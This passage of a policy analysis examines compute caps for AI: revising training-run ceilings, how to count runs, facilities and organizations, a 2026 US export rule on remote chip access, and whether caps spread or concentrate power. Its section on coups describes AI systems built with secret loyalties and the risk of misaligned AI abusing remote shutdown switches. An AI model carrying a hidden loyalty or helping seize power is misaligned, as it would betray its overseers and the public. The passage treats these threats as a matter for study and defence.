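Supporters of a run ceiling would answer much of this evidence by lowering the ceiling as methods improve, counting post-training toward it, and restricting research that makes training more efficient.

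Regular revision is the least controversial of these measures. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil under which governments would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Measures with milder thresholds also allow revision. The EU AI Act leaves it to the EU's AI Office, President Biden's revoked order left it to the Secretary of Commerce, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have left it to a state agency.

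A yearly meeting may be too slow. If methods improve threefold between meetings, the ceiling becomes three times as loose before anyone can correct it. If they improve sixtyfold, it becomes sixty times as loose. Revising thresholds every couple of months, as Heim and Koessler suggest, would reduce the error to about 20% at the slower rate and a factor of two at the faster one. A regulator would also have to know about improvements that companies keep secret. The tests proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues might miss these if a company kept its best methods out of the models it submitted.

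Counting post-training compute toward a cap closes an obvious loophole, though it would not have changed the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In Epoch AI's illustration, the older approach costs $202 million including post-training, and the newer one costs $22 million. Counting post-training matters more if it keeps growing. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that developers are increasing it tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would equal pre-training after eight months, and a cap that excluded post-training would then miss half of the run's compute.

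Help from another model is harder to account for. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude this way. Generating 13 million answers of 1,000 tokens each with a 100-billion-parameter model would take about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.26% of a 10^24 FLOP ceiling. Counting the compute used to generate the answers would therefore do little to stop distillation. Also counting the compute used to train the stronger model would stop much more, but then almost any use of a leading model's output could put a small developer over the limit.

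A fixed ceiling would stay effective for much longer if research restrictions stopped methods from improving. The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would also cover work that makes their treaty harder to verify. Governments would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and using reports from whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that new development methods could weaken the agreement, and that some advances would make robust monitoring impossible.

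Barnett's results explain why the treaty relies on people as well as chips. It would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and about half of the innovations Barnett studied required no more hardware than eight of them. A government could find every large cluster and still miss a group of researchers developing more efficient methods on two ordinary servers. It would have to know what those researchers were working on, which is much more intrusive than counting their chips. Barnett accepts that slowing this research would delay the benefits of AI along with the risks, but considers the trade probably worthwhile.

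The restrictions would not have to work perfectly. If they cut yearly improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold, the compute needed for a given capability would take more than 12 years to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, instead of about two. If they cut it only to twofold, the same fall would take 3.3 years.

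## Where a run, a facility and an organization end

A law that caps computing power has to define the unit it caps. If one company trains a model on text generated by another company's model, the regulator must decide whether the other model's training counts as part of the same run. It must also decide whether two data centers used to train one model count as one facility, and whether a laboratory counts as one organization with a part-owner that rents it chips. These decisions can raise the total enough to put an otherwise legal project over the cap.

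### What counts toward one run

Anthony Aguirre proposes the broadest way of counting. He starts from a finished model and works backward through its *compute causal graph*, a term he defines in the appendixes to Keep the Future Human. The graph contains every digital computation whose result could have changed what the model produces, including the preparation of its data. If another AI model wrote some of the data, the computation that trained that model counts too, and so does any computation that went into that model's data. The chain stops only where a person made a significant change to the input. In doubtful cases the developer has to assume that a computation counts.

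Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP. A second model, trained with 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, used another 10^25 FLOP to generate some of the training data. The developer then fine-tunes the base model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The table compares Aguirre's method with the list in Recital 111 of the EU AI Act and with Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training.

| Computation | FLOP | Aguirre | EU recital | Pre-training only |
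|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the base model | 6 × 10^26 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Training the second model | 3.7 × 10^26 | Counts | Not listed | Doesn't count |
| Writing the synthetic data | 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Fine-tuning the base model | 3 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Total | | 1.01 × 10^27 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 |

Under Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the base model is legal at 9.8 × 10^26 FLOP, but the fine-tuning takes it over the limit, even though no single process in the example used more than 6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the second model had also written the fine-tuning data, its training would still count only once, because each computation appears in the graph only once.

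The EU's rules differ more when another company does the fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification took more than a third of the original's training compute. By the EU's count, the base model in the example took 6.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A company that fine-tunes the model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is well below that and takes on none of a provider's duties.

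A company that can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took faces a stricter test. For a model in the Act's systemic-risk category, the threshold drops to a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The same fine-tuning would use nine times that amount. A company that wants to modify a large model therefore has a good reason to ask the original developer how much compute it used.

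The one-third rule works for the EU because it only determines which company is responsible for the documents and tests the regulator requires, whereas a cap determines whether the model may exist at all. If the computing power used to modify a model didn't count toward its total, a series of modest changes could take the model far past the cap.

Aguirre's method prevents this, but it also turns a limit on one run into a limit on a family of models. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP on each new model and trains it partly on the previous model's answers. The totals for the first four models are 3, 6, 9 and 12 × 10^26 FLOP. The fourth model would be illegal, although the developer used no more computation on it than on the first. For someone worried about distillation, this is a strength, but the developer would have to stop using its own models to write training data or stop releasing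 new ones.

The method would also count help that a developer never asked for. Many web pages now contain text written by chatbots, so a developer that collects them could have to count the training compute of several leading models. The same problem arises when an AI model writes part of the training software, since different code could have produced a different model. Editing by people may mean that the earlier compute no longer counts, but Aguirre doesn't define how large a change must be to be significant.

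Whether failed experiments count toward a model's total also depends on whether a person or software chose which model to keep. If a developer makes 100 trial runs of 10^25 FLOP each and a researcher chooses the best result, that model's total is 10^25 FLOP. If software makes the choice, the definition implies a total of 10^27 FLOP, because the other 99 runs helped determine which model was kept. A researcher who merely approves the software's choice falls somewhere between these cases, and the developer would have good reason to claim that the researcher decided.

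This exemption matters a great deal because final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024. Most of the rest could go uncounted as long as people interpreted the results. Without the exemption, the total for a new model might include almost everything its developer had ever computed.

Aguirre would accept approximations. For a single model trained on data that people created, the total is the training compute that developers usually report. A developer seeking an exemption from strict liability because its model is small would only have to supply credible estimates, so honest developers could use the method. An inspector checking for dishonesty could compare the claimed FLOP with the hours the developer's chips had run, but couldn't tell from those records who or what wrote the training data.

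### When several sites train one model

A facility is much easier to define. It has an address and an owner, and an inspector can count the chips inside. But developers can train one model on chips at several sites, and they have ordinary commercial reasons to do so.

The main reason to split a training run across sites is electricity. A single location may not be able to supply enough power for a very large run, but many places have smaller amounts of spare capacity. Sevilla and Troynikov (2025), in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, conclude that a 10-gigawatt run on sites spread over thousands of kilometers would be feasible, but they expect developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Google had already used more than one data center to train Gemini Ultra, its leading model of late 2023.

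A 10-gigawatt project spread across 20 sites would be hard to hide. At roughly a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, it would power about ten million of them, or 500,000 per site. That is 50 times as many as a cap of 10^19 FLOP/s per site would allow, so the study is poor evidence that a developer could evade a low cap. It is better evidence against a high cap, because a limit of 500,000 H100-equivalents per site would permit all 20 sites and therefore a run on ten million.

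A 2026 study from MIRI finds that limits on individual sites would not, by themselves, reliably keep training runs small. Proposed remedies include tracking chips, setting thresholds for memory as well as speed, and protecting whistleblowers. A register of chips lets a regulator look at an owner's total instead of each building alone. Whistleblowers could report what a count of hardware can't reveal, such as the purpose of a project that several sites share.

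A law can also redefine a facility so that connected sites count as one. MIRI's draft treaty would do this if the owner had networked the sites for a joint task, but President Biden's executive order did not. An American export rule in force since November 19, 2026, counts "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link between them is enough.

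That definition covers far more than joint training. Cloud companies move customers' work between sites when one is busy, and keep copies of data at other sites in case one fails. Suppose a company has ten sites, each at the legal limit. If the law counts them as one facility because they share customers' work, that facility is at ten times the limit. A cap on facilities would then act much like a cap on the company.

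The company could comply by separating the sites, with some loss of reliability. But an inspector would have to confirm the separation by examining network connections and the software that assigns work, and would have to come back because an operator can change software in an afternoon. Site limits were attractive partly because inspectors could check them by counting chips, and the broader definition gives up some of that advantage.

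### Owners, tenants and investors

Lawyers already have ways to define the boundary of an organization, usually by its *ultimate parent*, the company at the top of a chain of ownership. If a group has 40 subsidiaries with 20,000 chips each, a regulator that counts by ultimate parent gets a total of 800,000. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, adds up revenue similarly. It treats companies as affiliates if one controls the other or if the same person controls both.

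These tests work well for chips that a group owns and uses itself, but much of the industry rents its chips. For example, a cloud company might own a million chips and rent 600,000 of them to an AI laboratory that owns another 200,000. Only 1.2 million chips are involved, but each organization's total depends on who counts as the legal holder of a rented chip.

| Whose total includes the rented chips | Cloud company | Laboratory |
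|---|---|---|
| The owner's | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| The user's | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| One combined group's | 1,200,000 in total | Included in the group |

Under a cap of 900,000 chips, the cloud company breaks the law if rented chips count toward their owner's total, but neither company breaks it if rented chips count toward the user's total. Counting them toward both would cover both the owner's power and the user's, but the totals would add up to 1.8 million. This double counting is harmless under a fixed cap, but under a cap set as a share of the world's chips, everyone's shares would add up to more than 100%, and lawmakers would have to state this in the law in advance.

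The length of the lease matters too. A developer that rents 100,000 H100s for 29 days can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization. Its average over a year is only about 7,900 chips, which would take the full year to do the same run. A regulator that wants to slow training has to count the chips a company holds at any one time. A regulator worried about lasting dominance might prefer the yearly average, so that one busy month doesn't put a company over the cap.

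The last row of the table applies when the law treats the cloud company and the laboratory as one organization, which it might do if one has invested in the other. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of it and also sold it computing power. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and supply it with chips. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that such partnerships gave the cloud companies some consultation and control rights, and required the laboratories to spend much of the investment on their partners' services.

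A test of majority ownership would treat Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic as separate organizations. If the threshold were a 25% stake, Microsoft and OpenAI would have formed one group in October 2025, and a later sale of shares could have separated them again even if no chips had moved. A looser test that grouped every large investor with its laboratory would treat Amazon and Google, which are rivals in the cloud business, as one organization because both are large investors in Anthropic.

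A regulator could avoid this by adding a share of the laboratory's chips to each investor's total without treating the investors as one organization. An owner of 27% would be assigned 27% of the chips, or 216,000 of the 800,000 in the example. This is easy to calculate, but it measures an investor's claim on profits better than its control over the laboratory. A small shareholder who can veto the laboratory's largest decisions might have more control than a passive one with twice the stake.

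### A rule that combines two boundaries

The November 2026 export rule had to deal with most of these problems. Since October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security had restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI compute and about a third (equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s) of its compute in clusters large enough to train leading models. ChinaTalk describes these figures as illustrative.

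Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that will provide certain companies with access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold to 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Only the access these companies receive counts toward the threshold, whatever the size of the data center. A site with 100,000 H100s is below the threshold if it rents 500 of them to a Chinese company and the rest to Europeans.

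Suppose an operator in Malaysia has three sites. A Chinese company rents 300 H100s at each of two sites, and its Singaporean subsidiary rents 300 at the third. Each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the supplier needs a license, because the facility test combines the sites and the entity test combines the subsidiary with its parent, bringing the total to 14.2 million TPP. If the sites operated separately, or if the Singaporean company had no Chinese parent, the same chips would stay under the threshold.

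The entity test covers more than formal ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires suppliers to look for direct or indirect ownership or control, in order to cover companies that restructure or spin off a subsidiary. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule can apply when the customer has no Chinese owner but trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it. A regulator who applied that idea to a cap on holdings would count the chips toward the total of whoever benefits from the work.

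BIS relies on chip sellers to check all this. They must obtain information about how a foreign data center screens its own customers. If the data center refuses or can't provide enough, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. A data center that already has its chips also needs a license before it starts providing more than the threshold to covered companies, even if it had no part in importing them. Those already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one.

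BIS also claims that an older rule contains a second test, under which a chip was always "for" a Chinese company if that company was a data center's main remote user, with more than half of its total compute. The two tests can conflict. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a small site's 1,000 H100s is below the new threshold of 12 million TPP but above 50%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that Nvidia has begun requiring partners to provide 51% of their services to clients outside China. A data center with 100,000 H100s could meet that condition and still rent 49,000 to a Chinese company, about 65 times the new threshold.

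The rule adds up what one data center, or a linked group of them, supplies to covered companies. It doesn't add up everything that a Chinese company rents around the world, so it isn't a per-entity cap, even though it has provisions on parent companies and control. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated suppliers would have 7,000 in total, but none of the suppliers would cross the threshold.

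### What critics of the export rule dispute

Lawyers question whether BIS has the authority to make the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over cloud access. Congress has not passed the bill, which WilmerHale sees as a sign that BIS may lack some of the authority it now claims.

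The percentage test is even more contentious, because BIS says the test has applied since 2023 and advises companies that broke it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about earlier data centers contestable. A company that relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 could reasonably object that it could not have known that a chip it rented out counted as an export to the tenant.

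Other critics think the rule covers too little. It applies to exports, so it doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this point. The rule also exempts computing power that companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, if someone reports the arrangement to BIS. This exemption depends on what the chips are used for, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to verify.

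The data centers in Johor, Malaysia, where ChinaTalk finds most of the known overseas compute with likely Chinese tenants, are easy to find, but their users are harder to identify. DayOne, the company that runs the two largest, describes its main customer only as "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk guesses that this is probably ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. If so, an inspector would still need to know whether the chips rank videos, which is exempt, or train new models.

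Intermediaries make the customer even harder to identify. According to people in the industry, Chinese AI companies are already looking for ways to use American and European data centers through local firms with no obvious ties to China (Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*). They consider these arrangements risky and doubt they will yield clusters large enough for training. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule blocks will delay China's growth in frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The delay therefore depends heavily on whether BIS tries to identify the real tenants and can do so. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly.

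The license process leaves room for weak enforcement. BIS will decide applications case by case and has not published the factors it will consider. WilmerHale notes that BIS also doesn't explicitly define how much computing power is "significant" enough for an existing data center to need a license, although it seems to mean the 12 million TPP threshold. China's Ministry of Commerce objects to the rule itself, calling it an abuse of export controls.

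### Defining a boundary and checking it

A single physical site is the easiest unit to define and check if the law ignores its connections to other sites. If linked sites count together, the ultimate parent company may be an easier boundary to define. Company law and export law have used that boundary for years, and lawyers will usually agree on which company is at the top of a group. They are more likely to disagree about whether two data centers that share customers and copies of data are one facility.

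Checking an organization's boundary is harder than checking a building, but renting computing power leaves records that an inspector can compare. The cloud company and its customer each have a record of the lease, and the company that sold the chips has another. For a false account to hold up, several companies would have to lie consistently, or an owner would have to stay hidden from all of them.

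A training run has no outside party in a similar position. Aguirre's definition is precise enough to produce a number if the developer is truthful about its data. A narrower definition is easier to apply but leaves out the models that helped. Under either definition, a cloud provider can confirm how long the chips ran, but usually only the developer knows what they were running.

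## Whether a cap spreads power or moves it

A cap on each organization's share of the world's AI chips limits how concentrated chip ownership can become. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the holders' shares. If one company holds everything, the index is 1. If five companies hold a fifth each, it is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. Antitrust agencies calculate the index with percentages, so 0.2 becomes 2,000 and the maximum is 10,000.

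Suppose no holder's share *x* may exceed *s*. Because the shares add up to 1, there must be at least 1/*s* holders. And since no *x* is above *s*, no *x*² is above *s* × *x*, so

HHI = sum of *x*² ≤ *s* × sum of *x* = *s*.

A cap of 20% therefore guarantees at least five holders and an index of at most 2,000. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so ownership could still be highly concentrated under this cap. A cap of 18% would rule that out. A share cap also makes alliances harder. To control more than half of the chips, at least three holders have to combine under a 20% cap, and at least eleven under a 5% cap.

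### Five owners may not be five powers

The index is calculated as if every holder were independent. Suppose one company has half of the world's chips and ten others have 5% each, which gives an index of 2,750. To comply with a 20% cap, the large company sells chips worth 20% of the world's total to one new firm and 10% to another. The index falls to 1,150. But if the large company finances both firms and they can run only its models, that company still directs half of the world's chips. A regulator who counted the three companies as one group would get 2,750 again.

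A government can also command companies that have no ties to each other. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of research on the harms of language models, cites an estimate that the largest American cloud companies hold 60% of high-end computing capacity. Under a cap of 20% per company, three American companies could still hold all of that 60%, and their government could requisition it in an emergency. A cap on each country's share would address this, but it would be much harder to negotiate. The AI Diffusion Rule set limits for countries, but its purpose was to preserve America's lead.

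A cap may not spread power much even among companies. According to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. If their shares were equal, each would have about 22%, and capping each company at 20% of cloud capacity would reduce their combined share only to 60%.

### Power from data, models and money

Chips are one of several things a dominant company can withhold. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) lists four chokepoints: computing resources, data, models and distribution channels. A company that owns a popular operating system or office program can offer its own AI to hundreds of millions of existing users, while a rival with the same number of chips has to find its own customers.

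Controlling models is already lucrative. Brookings cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech which found that closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open models are often cheaper. Customers build software around one developer's model, which makes switching expensive. When OpenAI changed how other programs connect to its GPT-3.5 models, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations, and a cap on OpenAI's chips would not have protected them.

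Money links these advantages. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which computing power leads to better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. A share cap breaks the cycle at the last step by limiting how many chips the company can buy. The company can still spend the revenue on data, researchers, acquisitions or lobbying. It can also fund research into better methods, which Barnett found often needs little hardware.

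*LLM Harms* reports that some antitrust scholars have proposed "compute quotas" modeled on spectrum caps, which limit how much of the radio spectrum one telephone company may hold. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* focuses more on how companies connect the layers of the industry (chips, cloud computing, models and applications). A cloud company that also sells models can favor them over its customers' models. Open models are unlikely to solve this problem, according to the article, because they too need chips and cloud services from the same few suppliers.

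The article also argues that ordinary antitrust cases are probably not enough, because they begin after the harm, take years, and deal with one company's conduct at a time, under doctrines that American courts have narrowed over four decades. It recommends rules that apply in advance, such as a law that bars a cloud company from selling its own models or requires it to serve competitors on equal terms. Governments and user-owned cooperatives could also offer computing services.

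These rules and a share cap address different problems. A cloud company with 15% of the world's chips would comply with a 20% cap even if it gave its own laboratory the earliest and cheapest access. A rule requiring equal terms would forbid that, but it wouldn't stop the company from growing until it held half of the world's chips. Equal treatment of customers would do little to prevent one company from running far more AI workers than anyone else.

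A government can spread the benefits of a monopoly's research without dividing its equipment, as the United States did with AT&T. The company's monopoly profits paid for Bell Labs, whose inventions led to semiconductors and solar cells. But AT&T also kept some inventions off the market, including the answering machine, because it feared they would hurt its business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made AT&T license its existing patents, more than 7,800 of them, for free, and barred it from industries outside telecommunications. Corrigan cites economists who found that the settlement increased follow-on innovation outside telecommunications by 15%. A similar order today could make a leading AI company share its methods, although some of those methods might help others build dangerous models.

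### More developers, more attempts

A share cap can slow the largest training runs at first and later put them within reach of more developers. A run of 10^29 FLOP would be a hundred times larger than today's leading ones. At 40% utilization, the company with half of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips could complete it in about nine months, while its competitors with 5% each would need almost eight years. Under a 20% cap, even the largest owner would need about two years. Once the number of chips worldwide had doubled, an owner at the cap could finish in just under a year, and up to five owners could be that large.

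Five developers have more chances to make a fatal mistake than one. If each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%, compared with 1% for a single such developer. If an illegal seizure of power would be equally bad, replacing one developer with five reduces the total risk only if it cuts the yearly chance of a seizure by more than about 3.9 percentage points.

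The 1% is the weak point in this calculation, because competition would change it. Developers who fear losing may skip safety work, but they may also criticize each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and compete for customers who want reliable products. Their mistakes may also not be independent. Corrigan warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few companies build nearly identical systems with the same blind spots. In that case, an accident might be no more likely with five developers than with one, but all five might have it at once.

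Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar weigh these effects in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They consider whether Western governments should merge all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people. A merger would reduce racing within the West. It would also combine the companies' chips, which might give the United States a larger lead over China and more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a government that had justified the merger as a way to win the race might find it politically hard to slow down.

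The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project has fewer systems to defend and could draw on government protection, but it would be a more valuable target. Forethought concludes that centralization is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power, but stresses that this is only a best guess. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends the opposite, a joint project led by the United States and its allies. It acknowledges that a purely national project could undermine democracy, but predicts that a shared cluster with several decision-makers would be safer and less prone to misuse.

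The disagreement is partly about whether anyone could make a single project obey its own rules. Such a project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could forbid it to fund political campaigns. Forethought replies that these limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so a powerful project could abandon them more easily than it could escape real competitors. This is a strong reason to avoid having only one developer, but a weaker reason to prefer twenty to five, since both numbers leave competitors in place. *ai centralization and the one ring*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise suggests that having several projects could remove much of the concern about a single dominant one.

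How much a share cap would intensify a race also depends on how close it brings the followers to the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a follower whose research capacity grows with the square root of their compute. A follower that learns nothing from the leader needs half the leader's compute to keep pace, or 71% of its research capacity. The model is about countries, but its formula can be tried on the companies in the earlier example. When the largest company has 50% of the chips, a rival with 5% has 32% of its research capacity. Cutting the leader's share to 20% would raise that figure to 50%. The rival would be closer, but it would still fall further behind unless it bought more chips or copied the leader's methods.

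### Coups

People trying to seize power illegally have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, many of whom have refused. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey them personally. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later adopts. A small group could also keep exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

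A share cap helps mainly against exclusive access to powerful AI. If several companies have similar numbers of chips, each is more likely to have AI that can detect or resist another's attempt to seize power. But a single company could still be dangerous under the cap. At ten copies of a model per H100, running a million copies takes 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the world's frontier chips. Safety would depend on the other chip owners noticing the attempt and being willing to oppose it.

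Much of the danger arises inside a single company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next AI system and begin to use it for their own ends. A company with 4% of the world's chips could have the best model for several months, and a 20% cap would not require it to tell anyone or divide control of the model among its staff. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar instead propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and share advanced capabilities with several independent parties.

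Having more developers makes it easier to discover a secret loyalty in an AI system, because more outside experts have the skill to find it and a commercial reason to expose it. It also increases the number of people who could plant one. A government that buys AI from several suppliers can compare their systems, but this doesn't protect the country if its army relies on a single supplier for everything important.

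A head of government who wants to stay in power illegally is a different problem, because he or she may be able to give orders to every company at once. Having several AI projects instead of one still helps a little. Forethought points out that the United States has only one president, with limited time, so several projects would probably have looser ties to the White House than one would. But a law that caps companies and exempts the state could leave the most dangerous holder of computing power without a limit. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a government project could monopolize the necessary chips, effectively banning frontier training elsewhere without formally nationalizing any company.

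### Who gains from a run ceiling

A ceiling on each training run removes one advantage of owning more computing power. If nobody may train above 10^27 FLOP, the leader can't respond to a competitor by training a model ten times larger, and smaller developers have time to reach the same size. But the number of copies of its models each company can run remains as unequal as before.

Whether catching up in model size matters depends on what people use AI for. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes tasks where performance has a useful maximum from tasks where more is always better. A spelling checker that catches every error can't improve, so a smaller company eventually matches it. In hacking or trading, even a slight advantage over an opponent may be worth a great deal. The paper concludes that restricting a rival's compute only delays the rival in the first kind of task but can preserve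 a lasting gap in the second. A cap that applied to everyone would stop the leader from widening that gap by training larger models.

That argument requires the leader to obey the same ceiling as everyone else. MIRI's treaty would exempt models trained before it took effect.

*The Closing Window* (2026), which analyzes a similar plan, makes the same exemption. A company with a closed model trained with 10^27 FLOP could keep selling access to it, while a newcomer could use no more than 10^24 FLOP to train one.

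The newcomer could catch up by using better methods, which would take just over six years if methods improve threefold a year. But the same plans would restrict research into such methods. If the restrictions slowed improvement to 1.2-fold a year, catching up would take about 38 years. A research ban that works better as a safety measure would therefore also protect companies that finished their models in time for longer.

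Open models would weaken this protection, because anyone with enough chips could run them. Governments could weaken it further by requiring owners of older closed models to sell access to competitors on equal terms, as antimonopoly scholars recommend for cloud services. Competitors could then use the models without receiving their parameters. Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is less of a problem, since newcomers could legally train models about as large as today's leading ones.

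### Who gains from a site limit

A limit on each site would remove the advantage of owning one enormous data center, but a rich company can build many small ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) expects the largest cloud companies to stay ahead even if developers learn to train across distant sites, because those companies can quickly adopt any method that works. They can also better afford the hardware. Very fast memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

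Small owners could even lose power under MIRI's treaty, which would make many of them move their chips to large monitored sites. In the plan that *The Closing Window* analyzes, only monitored data centers would receive new chips. A university with 40 chips would then depend on the operator of an approved site for space, power and access. Unless the law required operators to accept small owners on fair terms, power would shift from those owners to the operators.

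A limit on global chip production would have a similar effect. Sastry and colleagues warn that it would probably make computing more expensive and hurt users who already struggle to afford it. The largest companies could outbid these users for scarce chips.

### The power of the enforcer

Every cap gives someone the authority to stop other people's computing. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the qualities that make compute easy to govern allow both legitimate use and abuse. A regulator that can count chips and deny access to them can use that power to stop a dangerous training run or to punish a critic of the government.

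How much power a regulator gains depends on how it enforces the cap. An inspector who visits twice a year can report a violation, but a court may have to decide what happens next. Under Aguirre's plan, chips would need regular permission from a remote governor. If each permission lasted a week, the governor could shut down a company within days by not renewing it. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe how regulators might use audits, cameras, cable inspections and records of chip communication to enforce limits on connections between chips. Together these could reveal a great deal about a company's work.

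Sastry and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement, a "compute reserve". A government or group of governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices, then sell or rent them out at the pace it considered safe. After a worrying review, for example, it might fill only half of each order for six months. This would give the reserve's managers great influence over which companies survived. The reserve could slow AI without expropriating anyone, but it would temporarily put most new chips under one owner.

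A company might also capture the regulator. A large laboratory that helped write the rules could persuade officials to count a rival's rented chips toward the rival's total but exempt the laboratory's own. Sastry and colleagues also mention hackers and misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as possible abusers of remote switches.

Under the proposal in Keep the Future Human, only a few large companies would face the controls, and outsiders could inspect the monitoring software to confirm that it collected only measurements of computing activity. The essay also argues that limits on hardware are compatible with public or decentralized AI projects meant to counter concentrated power. These safeguards would do much to protect privacy but less to limit the power to switch chips off, since whoever holds that power doesn't need to know what a company is computing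 in order to stop it.

Legal limits matter more for that. Sastry and colleagues want statutes to specify which controls a regulator may use, what information it may demand and whom it may regulate. They would exclude consumer hardware, review the rules at least once a year, and add public consultation, whistleblower protection, internal inspectors and access to the courts. These safeguards work best against a regulator that makes mistakes or exceeds its authority. They are less useful against a government that ignores judges. A company may also go bankrupt before it wins its case if its chips have been off for three months.

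Several parties could also share the switch. In Sastry and colleagues' version, chips would start a very large job only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. This would give each party a veto. If five parties each approved a harmless run 90% of the time, independently of one another, all five would approve it only 59% of the time. Requiring only four approvals would raise that to 92%, but four parties could then overrule a fifth that had noticed a real danger.

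The same choice arises when the parties want to stop a run that has already begun. If any one of them can shut down the chips, each can demand favors by threatening to do so. If four must agree, a single government can't abuse that power, but an illegal run can continue while they argue.
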